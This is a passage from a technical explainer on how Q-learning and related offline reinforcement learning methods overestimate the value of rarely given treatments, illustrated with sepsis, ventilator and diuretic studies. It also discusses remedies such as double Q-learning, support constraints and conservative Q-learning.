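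With inference-aware optimisation, the analyst instead specifies the gain λ and the z-score z that the policy should reach. The method changes the policy only if the change adds less than 2λ/z² to the variance per unit of expected gain. Doubling the required z-score cuts this limit to a quarter.

With cross-validation, the analyst doesn't have to state a confidence level, but some of the original problem returns, because the analyst estimates how well each β performs and keeps the one with the highest estimate. If a small β leads to policies that use rare treatments, the estimates for those policies are the noisiest, so the small β may be chosen by luck.

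## How overestimation grows over a sequence of treatment decisions

Doctors in intensive care adjust a patient's doses many times, and each choice affects the later ones. To advise on these choices, a system has to estimate a dose's benefit given all the treatment that will follow. The usual methods assume that doctors will give the dose with the highest estimated benefit at every later step. The optimiser's curse then applies at each step, and the overestimates add up.

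### States, actions and Q-values

Reinforcement learning divides treatment into steps. At each step the patient is in a state s, which summarises their measurements and history, and the doctor takes an action a, such as giving a certain dose. The patient then moves to a new state s′, and the analyst assigns a reward r for the immediate result. In studies of intensive care the reward is often zero until the end, when it is positive if the patient survives and negative if they die.

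A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 100 that arrives 13 steps from now counts as 100 × 0.95¹³ = 51. With γ = 0.99 it counts as 88.

The Q-value of an action is the expected total of these discounted rewards if the doctor takes that action now and follows a given policy π afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …].

### The Q-learning update

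Q-learning estimates the Q-values of the best possible policy. It starts with arbitrary values and goes through the recorded steps one at a time. After each step it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where α is a small number that sets how far the estimate moves. The quantity r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is called the target. It adds the reward just received to the highest estimated value in the patient's next state.

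Suppose a patient receives a dose whose estimated value is 0.50 and moves to a state where five doses have estimates of 0.45, 0.52, 0.48, 0.63 and 0.50. With no reward yet and no discounting, the target is the highest of these estimates, 0.63. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, the estimate for the first dose rises from 0.50 to 0.513. If all five doses are truly worth 0.50, this rise comes entirely from chance error in one estimate. When the algorithm next updates the preceding step, the inflated 0.513 may be the highest estimate in its state and become part of the target for that update. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the same process, in which a biased update inflates the values of earlier states.

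Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this overestimation as a main reason Q-learning often failed when combined with neural networks and similar models. They and other researchers traced it to specific causes such as noise or models that were too inflexible. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, showed that it can occur whenever the estimated values are inaccurate, whatever the cause.

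### Four decisions among five equal doses

A simple case shows how fast the error can grow. A patient needs four doses in a row, each chosen from five levels. The true chance of survival is 0.50 whichever doses the doctor chooses. Each estimate of that chance has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.10, about what 25 patients per dose would produce.

At the last decision, the highest of the five estimates averages 0.62, which is 1.16 standard deviations too high. This becomes the target for every dose at the third decision, so the estimates there are scattered around 0.62 instead of 0.50, and the highest of them averages 0.73.

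| Decision | True value | Average target for each dose | Average of the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth (last) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| First | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

By the first decision, the model predicts that 97% of patients will survive, although half will die.

The calculation assumes that the errors at each decision are independent of the errors at later ones, and that each target averages over many patients, so that later errors add to the bias but not to the spread. As with a single decision, the bias would be smaller if one treatment were clearly best or if the treatments' estimates shared errors. The calculation also leaves out discounting, which does little to limit the bias. With γ = 0.99, the bias after 20 steps is 18 times the one-step bias instead of 20 times.

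Overestimation gets worse with more options, as *Maxmin Q-learning* points out. With 25 doses instead of five, the average estimate after four decisions would be 1.29, but a probability cannot exceed 1. A regression or neural network can produce such values unless the analyst limits its range. A model that calculates survival from observed proportions cannot, so its estimates would cluster just below 1.

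### When the inflation changes the choice

Van Hasselt and colleagues note that if every value were inflated equally, the ranking of the doses would not change. In practice, the inflation depends on how much data there is about the states that a dose leads to.

Suppose dose A leads to a common state where the true chance of survival is 0.50 and the estimates for the five possible next doses each have an error of 0.02. Dose B leads to a rare state where the true chance is 0.45 and the errors are 0.10. The average target is 0.52 for A and 0.57 for B. The model therefore rates B more than four percentage points higher than A, although B is actually five points worse.

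The inflated value comes from the next decision, so correcting it requires more data on the rare state, not on how patients move to the next state after A or B. In a single decision, an analyst can look for the optimiser's curse by checking how many patients received the recommended treatment. This check can miss the problem in a sequence, because even when many patients received the recommended dose, its high estimated value may come from rare treatments several steps later.

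### Why recorded data do not correct the error

When an algorithm can act, as in a computer game, it tries the actions it overvalues, gets worse results than it predicted and lowers its estimates. Letting an algorithm experiment like this on patients would be unethical, so researchers use offline reinforcement learning, which learns only from existing records. If the algorithm overestimates the benefit of a dose, its estimate stays high because no doctor gives the dose to test it. Going through the same records again repeats the same errors.

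More records from the same hospitals would reduce the errors for doses that doctors sometimes give, but not for doses they never give. In a simple table of Q-values, an action that never occurs keeps its starting value. Suppose the values start at zero and the reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death. In a state where 60% of patients die whichever usual treatment they receive, each of those treatments has a value of about −20. An untried treatment still has a value of zero, so it ranks first. A neural network also has no data on the untried treatment, so it extrapolates a value from other patients and doses.

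### Double Q-learning

Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, proposed a remedy that resembles sample splitting. The algorithm keeps two sets of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, and updates only one of them at each recorded step. To update Q₁, it finds the action with the highest value in Q₁ but uses that action's value in Q₂ for the target:

target = r + γ Q₂(s′, argmaxₐ′ Q₁(s′, a′)).

If the errors in Q₁ and Q₂ are independent, a dose that Q₁ overestimates by chance is no more likely than any other to be overestimated in Q₂. In the example with five equal doses, the target then averages 0.50 at every decision. Van Hasselt also showed that the method sometimes underestimates. If one dose is truly better than the others, a worse one will sometimes have the highest estimate in Q₁, so the average target falls below the value of the best dose.

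The method works only to the extent that the errors are independent. If the errors in Q₁ and Q₂ are normal, with equal spread and correlation ρ, a fraction ρ of the bias remains. With ρ = 0.8, the estimate after four decisions is still 0.87. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver's version for neural networks, Double DQN, evaluates the chosen action with an older copy of the same network. *Deep Double Q-learning* describes it as only a partial remedy.

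In double Q-learning, neither set of estimates has any data on a dose that nobody gave. If the estimates are stored in two tables that start with the same value for that dose, both tables will keep that value. Two networks of the same design, trained on the same kinds of patients, will tend to share the same extrapolation error, as the two straight lines did in the earlier dose example. Double Q-learning therefore reduces the error that comes from noise but leaves most of the extrapolation error.

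### The AI Clinician

The best-known clinical example concerns sepsis, which is life-threatening organ failure caused by infection. Doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, with little agreement on how much of each to give or when. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) tried to learn better doses from 17,083 admissions in MIMIC-III, a database from a Boston teaching hospital.

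They divided each patient's treatment into four-hour steps and used 48 variables to sort patients into 750 states. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor gave 25 possible actions. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.99. For tests on data from other hospitals, which had not recorded 90-day survival, they used survival to discharge instead.

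The AI Clinician team calculated its policy using policy iteration rather than the Q-learning update. They counted how often each action led from one state to another, treated these proportions as probabilities and calculated which action had the highest Q-value in each state. This method still selects the maximum of noisy estimates in every state and uses it to calculate the values of earlier states. As a safeguard, the team removed options with fewer than five observations.

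The AI Clinician was chosen from 500 versions of the model because its estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound on held-out Boston patients. It was then tested on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units. Its policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians. This implies that roughly 8% of patients or fewer would die under the policy, whereas 16.4% actually died in hospital. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's advice, though this can occur because sicker patients get larger doses. The policy recommended less fluid than the clinicians gave and would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%.

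Testing on data from other hospitals removed the bias from picking the best of 500 versions, but the weighted off-policy estimates still had problems. In the Boston data, they were usually higher for giving no drugs than for what the clinicians did.

### Too little treatment for the sickest patients

Three of that article's authors had helped write a warning about such systems a few months earlier, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018). The team trained its own policies on data from 19,275 sepsis patients in the same Boston database. The policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the most severe organ failure.

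Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The algorithm therefore estimated a low value for aggressive treatment and had almost no data on the alternative. Gottesman and colleagues explain that it rated the rarely tried treatment above the one with known poor results.

They also report a model estimate of about 70 for the value of the learned policy, which can hardly be right. With their discount factor of 0.95, an average stay of 13 steps and 21% mortality, the physicians' policy should be worth about 30, or about 51 if nobody died. A value of 70 would require both no deaths and much shorter stays. The result resembles the 97% survival in the stylised example, but maximisation may not be the only cause, since a poor summary of the patients' condition can also inflate values.

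The recommendations were also unstable. With 100 states, Gottesman and colleagues repeated the sorting of patients into states from four other random starting points and retrained the policy each time. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. Choosing at random among 25 actions would give 4% agreement, so the policies agreed more often than chance, but most recommendations depended on an arbitrary step in the analysis.

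### A disputed re-implementation

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the system from its published description, using data from 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. They show one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while their version of the system advised no treatment. They blame the method of evaluation, the coarse four-hour steps, and a reward based only on survival and not on blood pressure.

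The later paper *How Consistent Are Clinicians?* (Park, Sivaraman and Perer, 2024) connects Jeter and colleagues' criticism with the optimiser's curse. It summarises the criticism as a problem with severely ill patients, for whom common treatments have consistently low values while rare ones may have high but noisy values. Jeter and colleagues did not describe the problem that way, and a single patient could not establish this explanation, which is closer to what Gottesman and colleagues found.

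The AI Clinician's developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and a much narrower group of patients, and that one patient's case proves nothing about the original system. They also stressed that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept and far from ready for clinical use.

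On rare treatments, they answered that the system chose only among actions clinicians took fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the recommended action. In the other 237 states, almost a third of the total, 5% or fewer did.

They also reported that their model's simulated death rate, 22.47%, almost exactly matched the actual rate of 22.5%. But this simulation followed the clinicians' policy, so, like the accuracy tests discussed earlier, it provides little evidence about the rarer treatments that the AI policy would use.

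### High doses based on a handful of patients

Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) examined those rarer treatments in *Trajectory Inspection*. They replicated the AI Clinician on 20,090 admissions using the developers' code, so the objection to Jeter's re-implementation applies much less here. They then looked at the 100 states where clinicians had least often taken the recommended action.

| In these 100 states | Recommended action | Most common action |
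|---|---|---|
| Average share of clinicians' decisions | 1.5% | 35.7% |
| Average number of observations per state | 6.4 | 154.5 |
| States where the action includes a vasopressor | 87 | 1 |

The recommended vasopressor dose was large in 49 of the 100 states. Together, the 100 states made up 26% of all recorded steps, so they were not rare.

One of the patients was a woman recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Clinicians most often gave patients in her state 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressor. The learned policy recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor, which would probably have increased her risk of fluid in the lungs. Only six patients in the training data had received the recommended combination in that state, which was enough to pass the safeguard of five observations, and all six survived. Of the 161 who had received the common treatment, 148 survived, or 92%. If the recommended combination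 had the same survival rate, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time.

Gottesman's policies gave too little treatment and the AI Clinician seems to give too much, but the same mechanism can explain both. Doing little is rare for very sick patients, who usually receive aggressive treatment, and a high vasopressor dose is rare for stable patients, who usually receive none.

Ji and colleagues say only that the high doses may be linked to small samples. They also found errors that more patients would not correct. When they used the model to simulate patients under the learned policy, 52.8% of those who left intensive care and survived were still on vasopressors at the end, compared with 4.9% in the training data. Doctors normally wean patients off these drugs and monitor them before discharge.

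Part of the reason was how the developers had prepared the data. They cut off long stays after 20 steps and recorded the patient's eventual survival or death as if it had followed immediately. The model learned from these records that a critically ill patient might be discharged at any moment. Using the highest vasopressor dose in each four-hour step may have added to the problem, because a patient could come off the drug early in a step and still count as receiving it. A premature discharge brings the reward forward, so these errors can raise the estimated value of a treatment that would not help.

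The developers' reply came before this replication and doesn't address it. They have since added safety rules to the system.

### How little the recorded doses predict

The stylised example assumed that all doses were equally good. Park, Sivaraman and Perer tested whether something similar might hold for sepsis. Using hourly records from 33,779 patients, they trained 81 models to predict how three measures of illness severity would change over the next 6 to 18 hours. Only some of the models used the doses given during that time as inputs.

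The doses barely improved the predictions. Models trained with them did about equally well when the researchers replaced the real doses with zeros or shuffled them among patients. A separate model predicted the doses poorly from the patient's condition, especially for fluids, so similar patients did receive different doses. Those differences had little measurable connection with what happened next.

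If the true differences between doses are small, a system that picks the highest of 25 estimates will often choose a dose whose estimate is highest only by chance. But Park and colleagues call their results preliminary and acknowledge that a better model might make more use of the doses. Prediction error is also insensitive to differences between doses that could matter to patients. If two equally common doses differed in effect by 0.2 standard deviations, knowing the dose would reduce the typical error by only about 0.5%. Sicker patients also get higher doses, which could hide a real benefit in the records.

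*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) drew a much bolder conclusion from similar data, judging with 99% confidence that 69.9% of clinicians' recorded decisions were suboptimal. That confidence is justified only if the learned values are free of systematic errors such as the false discharges.

Research on the same task continues. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) still uses the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses from MIMIC-III, and relies on retrospective measures because the method cannot be tried on live patients. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) studies how critical care physicians respond to AI advice, and scores their choices against experts' ratings of each dose combination.

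## Limiting the choice to treatments with enough data

A support constraint excludes treatments with too little data, whereas ranking by a lower confidence bound penalises uncertain treatments but keeps them in the comparison. To apply the constraint, the analyst estimates how often clinicians gave each treatment to similar patients, discards treatments below a threshold, and picks the remaining treatment with the highest estimated value.

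Suppose the records contain 1,000 similar patients, each of whom received one of three doses. The numbers are invented.

| Dose | Patients | Survivors | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 720 | 80% |
| B | 95 | 79 | 83% |
| C | 5 | 5 | 100% |

The plug-in rule recommends dose C. But if the true survival rate were 80% on every dose, all five patients on C would still survive 33% of the time, and the highest of the three estimates would average about 88%. Without C, the higher of the other two would average just under 82%, so discarding C removes most of the overestimation. Some remains because B's estimate is also noisy. When B's estimate exceeds A's by chance, it is about 3 points too high on average.

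### Batch-constrained Q-learning

The best-known support constraint in offline reinforcement learning is batch-constrained Q-learning. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, adapted it to choices from a fixed list of actions, such as dose levels. They train a model G(a | s) to predict how likely the behaviour policy is to take action a in state s. An action stays in the running only if

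G(a | s) / maxₐ′ G(a′ | s) > τ,

where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. The algorithm then picks the remaining action with the highest Q-value.

In the example, the ratio is 1 for dose A, 95/900 = 0.106 for B and 5/900 = 0.006 for C. A threshold τ of 0.3 leaves only A. A threshold of 0.1 leaves A and B, and the rule recommends B because its estimated survival is higher. The method is ordinary Q-learning when τ is 0 and imitation of clinicians' most common choice when τ is 1.

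The threshold is relative, so it is stricter where clinicians agree. With τ = 0.3, a dose needs a share of 27% if the most common dose has 90%, but only 6% if the most common dose has 20%.

The limit also applies inside the Q-learning update, where the target uses the highest value among the permitted next actions. In the earlier example with five possible next doses, the target would fall from 0.63 to 0.52 if the dose with the highest estimate were too rare in the data to be permitted. This prevents inflated estimates for rare doses later in the sequence from raising the estimates for common doses earlier on.

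Fujimoto and colleagues tested the method on Atari video games, using 10 million recorded steps from one partly trained player. The existing algorithms they tried failed to outperform that player. The constrained version outperformed all of those algorithms and matched or exceeded the player's performance with its random moves removed. They compare it to a robust form of imitation and concede that matching the recorded player is often not enough. The game data were also easier to learn from than hospital records, because the player made a random move a fifth of the time in most episodes, whereas doctors don't give doses at random.

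*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if clinicians never give the best treatment in some state, the method cannot find it, no matter how many records there are.

### Minimum counts and safe policy improvement

A relative threshold does not depend on the total number of patients. If there were only ten similar patients, nine on dose A and one on dose C, the ratio for C would be 0.11, and C would pass a threshold of 0.1 based on one patient. A count-based mask requires a minimum number of patients per dose. In the group of 1,000, a minimum of 50 leaves A and B, and a minimum of 100 leaves only A. The AI Clinician's minimum of five observations would also keep C.

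Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, instead use counts to find a policy that is unlikely to do worse than the baseline, the policy that produced the data. For every action with fewer than N observations in a state, the new policy copies the baseline's probability of taking that action. It gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest value among those with at least N observations.

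| Policy | Dose A | Dose B | Dose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 90% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Minimum count 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Minimum count 50 | 0% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Minimum count 100 | 90% | 9.5% | 0.5% |

With a minimum of 100, the method returns the clinicians' policy. A hospital could do this by making no recommendation in such states and leaving the decision to the doctor.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the new policy is worse than the baseline by at most

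(4V / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N) · log(2·S·K·2^S / δ) )

minus the improvement that the data appear to show. Here V is the largest possible total reward, γ the discount factor, S the number of states and K the number of actions. Like the theorem behind Pessimistic Policy Learning, this one asks for far more data than hospitals have. With the AI Clinician's 750 states, 25 actions, rewards of ±100 and discount factor of 0.99, the first term exceeds 200 points, the whole distance between certain death and certain survival, unless N is above 40 million. The threshold therefore has to come from experiment. In simulations on a small grid maze and on randomly generated problems, Laroche and colleagues found that their method beat its competitors both on average and in the worst 1% of runs.

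They also tried a looser version, which may choose a rarely observed action less often than the baseline did, but never more often. If dose C had killed all five patients, this version would stop giving it, whereas the original would keep giving it to 0.5% of patients. The looser version has no proof of safety, though it did even better than the original in most of the simulations.

Both versions assume that the analyst knows the baseline policy exactly, but nobody knows the clinicians' policy exactly. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) extends the guarantee to a baseline estimated from the same data and reports little loss of performance in simulated tasks.

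### Sepsis, ventilators and diuretics

One of the first clinical uses was a 2018 sepsis policy, which Peng, Ding and colleagues described in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used data on 15,415 adults from the same Boston database as the AI Clinician, and the same kind of grid of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. For each patient state, they found the 300 most similar states in the training data and excluded any dose combination that clinicians had used in less than 1% of them, so three uses were enough to keep a combination.

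Their neural network still recommended the maximum dose of both drugs 3.8 times as often as physicians gave it. A support constraint limits which doses a policy may use but not how often it may use them. Even if only 2% of a group of similar patients received the maximum dose, the policy may recommend it for the whole group. Peng and colleagues then blended the network with a second policy, which copied the treatment of similar patients who had survived. The second policy had the opposite bias and hardly ever used vasopressors, perhaps because the survivors had been less ill.

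In *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied batch-constrained Q-learning with a threshold of 0.05. Each action was one of 18 combinations of oxygen concentration, the volume of each breath (tidal volume), and the pressure left in the lungs after breathing out (PEEP). They developed the policy on 21,595 patients from many American intensive care units and tested it on 5,105 from the Boston hospital.

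| Data | Physicians' mortality | Estimated mortality under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Development, many hospitals | 14.3% | 12.1% |
| Test, Boston | 30.6% | 29.1% |

These gains are doubtful. Liu and colleagues estimated mortality from the policy's expected rewards, using the relationship between reward and mortality seen among physicians' patients, so an overestimated reward would produce too low a mortality estimate. The 14.3% is also hard to reconcile with the 18.2% in-hospital mortality they report for the same patients, and the difference between the two figures is larger than the estimated benefit.

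The policy recommended low PEEP and high tidal volumes more often than physicians did. The usual strategy for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, is to protect the lungs with the opposite combination, high PEEP and low tidal volumes. Liu and colleagues suggest that this strategy may not suit every ventilated patient. But physicians may have given the protective settings to patients with worse lungs, so that the model wrongly attributed deaths to the settings. The support constraint can't detect this error, because both kinds of setting are common.

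The most careful of these studies is *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025). It covered 36,570 hospital stays in Michigan by patients who had needed oxygen in their first 24 hours. The only decision was whether to give a loop diuretic, which reduces fluid in the lungs, on each day for up to eight days. Lee, Tang and colleagues sorted patients into 60 clinical states and combined a batch constraint with a pessimistic model, which steers the policy away from options with uncertain results. They trained the policy on stays from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 6,805 stays from 2019.

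The final policy left the decision to clinicians in 36 of the 60 states, where the choice seemed to make little difference to the outcome. In 22 states it recommended what most clinicians did. Its recommendation differed from the majority's choice in only two states, where it always recommended a diuretic and clinicians had given one about a third of the time. Both options therefore had plenty of data in those two states.

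In the 2019 data, estimated mortality was 5.7% under the policy and 6.2% under the clinicians, a difference of 0.5 percentage points (95% interval −0.03 to 1.05). Among the 2,152 stays that passed through one of the two disputed states, it was 2.2% under the policy and 3.8% under the clinicians. Patients in those states were slightly older and had mild kidney impairment, which may be why doctors held back. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded reasons could bias the result.

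When the team removed the step that defers to clinicians, no policy met their minimum standard for reliable evaluation, even with the batch constraint and the pessimistic model. This is probably because small disagreements accumulate. If clinicians have a 70% chance of making the recommended choice each day, only 6% of eight-day stays will match the policy throughout. Deferring to clinicians when the options look equal also avoids the decisions where chance has the most influence on which option is ranked highest.

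### A language model that proposes the doses

A system can draw its options from a model of what clinicians do, instead of excluding rare doses with a threshold. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, trained a language model to predict clinicians' choices among the 25 sepsis doses from a written summary of the patient's measurements. The model gives every dose a probability, and at each four-hour step the system draws eight doses at random according to these probabilities. This yields between four and five different candidates on average.

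A separate numerical model, the critic, then makes two estimates of each candidate dose's long-term value. A large gap between the two suggests that the data contain little information about that dose. The system excludes doses with a large gap, unless every dose has one, and recommends the remaining dose whose lower estimate is highest.

In the three-dose example, ignoring the check on disagreement, dose C would be among the eight draws 4% of the time and would be chosen whenever it appeared. Dose B would be chosen 53% of the time and dose A 43%. More draws would give less protection against choosing a rare dose. With 100 draws, dose C would be chosen 39% of the time.

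The optimiser's curse still applies in the last step, but more weakly. For equally good doses, choosing among five estimates instead of 25 cuts the average overestimate from 1.97 to 1.16 standard errors. The reduction is probably greater in practice, since the doses with the noisiest estimates are seldom drawn. But the critic was trained only on doses that clinicians gave, so its values for rare candidates are extrapolations. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that drawing doses from the language model does not guarantee enough data for every selected dose.

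They tested the policy on 500 patients held out from the Boston database, scoring death as −1 and survival as 1. The policy's estimated value was 0.881, compared with 0.667 for clinicians, a difference of 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). Without the check on disagreement, the estimate was 1.022, which is higher than the value would be if every patient survived.

The impossible figure could reflect the optimiser's curse, but it could equally be noise in the evaluation. The weighting relied so heavily on a few patients that the 500 were only as informative as 1.9 equally weighted patients (the effective sample size). With a larger language model, the same unchecked policy scored 0.857. The evaluation models were separate from the critic but learned from the same training patients, so they may share its errors. At a Beijing hospital with 571 patients, the team refitted the numerical models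 and the policy chose only the vasopressor dose. The gain there was 0.058, and its interval included zero (−0.043 to 0.172).

### Limits from clinical knowledge

Frequency is a poor guide to safety when clinicians often do something dangerous. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), whose team includes developers of the AI Clinician, asked experts to define four hazardous decisions in sepsis treatment. They then counted how often clinicians in the Boston data made each one when the situation arose.

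| Situation | Hazardous decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor dose | 2.5% |
| Very low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Maximum fluid dose | 37.4% |

A threshold of 5% would exclude only the maximum vasopressor dose. The other three decisions are common enough to pass almost any limit based on the amount of data.

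Some of these decisions were probably deliberate. Festor and colleagues note that the data may include dying patients whose low blood pressure doctors chose not to treat, and patients with brain injuries who needed high blood pressure. An absolute ban would be wrong for these patients, so the team instead retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision. Clinicians had made such decisions at 2.2% of all recorded steps, while the original system recommended them at 2.0% and the retrained one at 1.9%.

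The reduction is small, partly because a large enough estimated benefit can outweigh a penalty. If the rewards for survival and death stayed at +100 and −100, then 30 points correspond to 15 percentage points of survival, and the system will still choose a hazardous dose whose estimated benefit is larger than that. Doses whose benefit is overestimated are the most likely to exceed this threshold. Removing the hazardous doses from the options would stop the system from recommending them, but it would then be wrong for the exceptional patients.

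Clinical rules can exclude a dose that is common but dangerous, though they cover only the hazards that someone thought to write down. Festor and colleagues list hazards that their rules omit, such as giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure. Limits based on data exclude rare doses even if nobody foresaw the danger, so the two kinds of limit work best together.

### Who counts as similar

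All the data-based limits depend on estimates of how often clinicians choose each treatment, and those estimates are uncertain too. Suppose clinicians' true probabilities for doses A, B and C are 90%, 9.5% and 0.5%. In repeated samples of 1,000 patients, dose B would pass the relative threshold of 0.1 only about 69% of the time, so whether the system can ever recommend B would depend on which patients happened to be in the records. A neural network that estimates these probabilities also extrapolates, so it may predict that clinicians sometimes give a dose that no similar patient received.

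The definition of "similar" matters even more. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients had failing kidneys and doctors gave all of them dose A. Dose B passes the threshold of 0.1 among all 1,000, so the system may recommend it to patients with failing kidneys, although none of them received it. Putting those 100 patients in a separate group would prevent this, but in smaller groups, more doses would fall below a minimum count.

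Missing data make the matching worse. In the ventilator study, two thirds of the patients in the larger database had gaps in their records, and for half of those patients the team had to fill in at least 87% of the values, mostly by copying the nearest measurement in time. Peng and colleagues' method always finds the 300 nearest states, but for an unusual patient, those states may not be very similar to the patient's own.

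Lee and colleagues measured how much the definition of the states can matter. They repeated their analysis using a single random split of the data both to derive the states and to choose the other settings. In the worst case, the resulting policy had an estimated mortality of 7.5%, higher than the clinicians' 6.2%. The policy from their full method, which compared many ways of defining the states across ten splits, had an estimated mortality of 5.7%.

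## Lowering the value of poorly supported treatments in offline reinforcement learning

A support constraint excludes doses with data below a threshold and treats the rest equally, however much data each has. Penalty methods instead lower each dose's estimated value, with larger reductions where the data are weaker. In a sequence of decisions, the penalty has to apply to the Q-learning target as well as the final choice.

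### The loss in conservative Q-learning

The best-known penalty method is conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Ordinary Q-learning with a neural network reduces the squared difference between each Q(s, a) and its target y, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. CQL adds two terms and minimises

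α · E[ Σₐ μ(a|s) Q(s, a) ] − α · E[ Q(s, a) ] + ½ · E[ (Q(s, a) − y)² ].

The first term is the average Q-value of doses drawn from a distribution μ, which might give every dose equal weight. Minimising it pushes those values down. The second term is the average Q-value of the doses that clinicians gave. It is subtracted, so minimising the whole expression pushes those values up. The third is the usual error, averaged over the recorded decisions. The number α sets the strength of the penalty (it is not the learning rate in the earlier update formula). Because the second term uses the recorded doses directly, the analyst doesn't need a model of the clinicians' propensities, which batch-constrained Q-learning does require.

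With a table of Q-values, the minimum has a simple form. Let β(a) be the clinicians' propensity for dose a in some state, and y(a) the average target after that dose. The part of the loss that depends on Q(a) is

α [μ(a) − β(a)] Q(a) + ½ β(a) [Q(a) − y(a)]².

Its derivative is zero when α[μ(a) − β(a)] + β(a)[Q(a) − y(a)] = 0, which gives

Q(a) = y(a) − α [ μ(a)/β(a) − 1 ].

A dose loses value if it is more common under μ than among clinicians, and gains value if it is less common. The table applies this to the three doses from the previous section, given to 900, 95 and 5 of 1,000 similar patients. It uses a uniform μ and α = 0.01.

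| Dose | Propensity β | μ/β | Shift | Estimated survival | Penalised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.37 | +0.006 | 0.800 | 0.806 |
| B | 0.095 | 3.51 | −0.025 | 0.832 | 0.806 |
| C | 0.005 | 66.67 | −0.657 | 1.000 | 0.343 |

Dose C falls from first to a distant last, and A and B are almost tied. C would still rank first if α were below 0.0027. The rule picks B when α is between 0.0027 and 0.0101, and A when α is higher.

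If nobody received a dose, β is zero and the formula no longer applies. If the Q-values are stored in a table, no recorded outcome limits how far that dose's Q-value can fall, so the loss keeps decreasing as the Q-value decreases without limit. Kumar and colleagues avoid this case in their proofs by assuming that every action occurs in the data. In a neural network, the Q-values of different doses and patients share parameters. This limits the fall, but it also means that the formula is only a guide.

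In the main version of the method, μ changes with the Q-values, giving each dose a weight proportional to exp Q(s, a). The first term then becomes α · E[ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) ], and the penalty falls mostly on the doses with the highest current Q-values. For the three doses, this version lowers C to 0.48 instead of 0.34 and leaves A slightly ahead of B.

The right α depends on the units of the reward. If the analyst scored survival as +100 and death as −100, as in the AI Clinician, an α of 0.01 would lower dose C's value of 100 by only 2 points, and C would still rank first.

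### A bound on the policy's value but not on every dose

Dose A's penalised value is higher than its estimate, so CQL does not give a lower bound for every dose. The shifts average zero when weighted by how often clinicians gave each dose: 0.9 × 0.0063 − 0.095 × 0.0251 − 0.005 × 0.657 = 0.

What Kumar and colleagues prove is a bound on the expected value of a policy π when μ equals π. The penalty then lowers the policy's value by

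α Σₐ π(a) [ π(a)/β(a) − 1 ] = α Σₐ [π(a) − β(a)]² / β(a).

The right-hand side is a sum of squares divided by positive numbers, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if the policy copies the clinicians. Statisticians call the sum the Pearson chi-squared divergence. Again with α = 0.01, the reduction for a policy that gives everyone the same dose is 0.001 for dose A, 0.095 for B and 1.99 for C.

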